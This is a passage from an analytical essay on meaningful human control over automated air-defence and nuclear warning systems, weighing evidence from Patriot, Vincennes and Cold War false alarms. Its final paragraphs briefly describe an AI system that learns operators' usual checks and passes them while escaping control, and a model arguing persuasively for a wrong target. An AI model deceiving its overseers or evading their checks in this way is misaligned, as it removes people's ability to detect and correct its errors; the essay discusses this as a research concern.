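The argument also relies on four cases that ended in disaster. When an operator doubts a track and refuses to fire, nothing is destroyed and there is usually no public report. Without a count of such refusals, the four failures can't show how often operators approve a target without really judging it. It is even harder to show that approval has come to involve less judgment over time, because nobody measured how well earlier crews judged their targets.

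The four cases don't have the same cause either. Only the Patriot case clearly involves too much trust in a computer. American investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed, and the Tor was probably in manual mode. More computing, in the form of a connection to air traffic data, might have saved the airliner that the Buk crew shot down. Bode and Watts answer that blaming "human error" hides the part that complicated systems play in how people fail. Their argument is convincing for *Vincennes*, whose large screens could not show altitude, but less so for the Buk launcher, which had been sent out without its command vehicle.

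The study also contains errors. It states in one passage that the instruments on *Vincennes* showed the airliner descending, although its account of the case correctly has the airliner climbing. It applies the 1987 law on human decisions to Patriot, which the law did not cover. It also describes Patriot's targeting algorithm as having been trained on a data set, while the British accident report it cites refers only to classification criteria. This last error matters most here because it makes Patriot look more like a system that learned from data than the evidence allows.

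The claim that a norm exists is difficult to test. American forces tightened the rules for firing Patriot after the accidents of 2003, but Bode and Watts regard such reforms as tactical changes that did not change the larger trend. They may be right, but if silence counts as acceptance and reforms as minor, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the norm. One example in their study goes against the trend. The maker of the Crotale says a new infrared camera lets operators see whether a radar contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone, which gives them more information for their judgment than before.

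The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway?* objects to concentrating on the operator. It imagines a drone that requests permission to strike a vehicle before it enters a residential area. With one second left, the operator is still thinking, so the drone fires, and six civilians die. The article argues that asking only whether this operator had meaningful control is the wrong question, because someone had already decided that the drone could fire without an answer. Bode and Watts accept that people exercise control earlier, through design and limits on use, but they consider the moment of use decisive because the earlier limits can fail, as they did in 2003.

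Horowitz doubts that the decay is inevitable. He expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, sometimes too little later, and ideally about the right amount in the end. But experience corrects misplaced trust only if people find out how the machine performed. Patriot's crews and commanders trusted it more after its first war. The Army claimed it had destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel, whereas a congressional report put the figure below 9 per cent.

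The argument is good evidence that a crew's approval can become a formality, especially when the crew is poorly trained and has only seconds to act. It does not show that this must happen or how often it has happened.

### A small and lopsided sample

All of these arguments rely on a small number of systems, many of them secret. Bode and Watts left Russia's A-135 missile defence system out of their catalogue because they could find almost nothing public about its automation. SIPRI reports the same difficulty with current nuclear warning systems. A lack of evidence that a computer has ever made a nuclear decision is reassuring only to the extent that such evidence would have become public.

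SAGE, Safeguard and Perimeter never faced a real attack, so there is no record of how their crews would have acted in one. Conclusions about automatic modes in war depend heavily on a single weapon, Patriot.

Accidents and alarms are also too rare to support firm estimates. Even if people mishandled 45 per cent of nuclear false alarms, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that all five described earlier would end safely (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

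Accounts of even well-known incidents conflict. In SIPRI's account of the alarm of 3 June 1980, NORAD telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, the President's national security adviser, to report 220 approaching missiles and then 2,200. He was preparing to tell the President when a third call cancelled the alarm. Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote that NORAD had seen no sign of a launch and that nobody had called the conference that would have included the President. Somebody may have telephoned Brzezinski anyway, but the accounts differ on whether the false warning came within one call of the President or was handled by officers well below him.

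Most of the detailed evidence is American, because the United States published more technical histories and accident reports than the Soviet Union. American caution does not prove caution elsewhere. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and SIPRI notes that a crisis could spread among them in more complicated ways than between two superpowers. It also cites the researcher Lora Saalman, who observes that China sees the benefits and risks of machine learning in nuclear forces differently from Western countries.

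### What the older computers could not do

Even a larger sample of old systems would not cover some of what newer AI can do or may soon do. Cold War computers performed particular tasks, such as matching weapons to aircraft or steering a missile. Horowitz limits his analysis to AI of that kind and excludes systems that could follow broad instructions and work out their own methods for new problems.

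A future system might plan a whole campaign, whereas Safeguard's computers would have defended against a single attack lasting minutes. Suppose software proposes 40 strikes over two weeks and an officer approves them one at a time. Each strike on an electrical substation may do limited harm, but together they may leave a city's hospitals without power. The officer has approved every strike, but if he never examined the plan as a whole, he did not choose that result. The nearest Cold War parallel is the American nuclear war plan, which also grouped attacks in ways a President could not easily undo. But military staff put that plan together and had months to check it.

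Newer AI can also produce arguments for its recommendations. NTDS displayed a ranking and an interception point, and an officer who disagreed chose another weapon. SIPRI (2025) warns that an unexplained AI recommendation may bias a leader towards acting. Explanations might help, since an officer who reads that the case against a building rests on one old photograph knows what to check. But a language model can write an equally fluent case for targeting the wrong building and answer each of the officer's doubts. In the earlier example of 200 proposals, the officer caught eight of the ten mistakes. If persuasive explanations reduced that to five, he would let five mistakes through instead of two. An army could measure this effect by planting known mistakes and comparing how many officers catch with and without explanations. Cold War exercises can't be used to measure it, because the computers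 used in them didn't explain their recommendations.

Hendrycks and colleagues raise a more distant possibility, that an AI system might appear to be under control when it is not. Faults in older computers often misled their operators, as when a failed circuit filled warning displays with random 2s. Officers could find that fault by checking the sensors directly, because the circuit could not adapt to their checks. An AI system that had learned which checks its operators normally made might pass every one of them.
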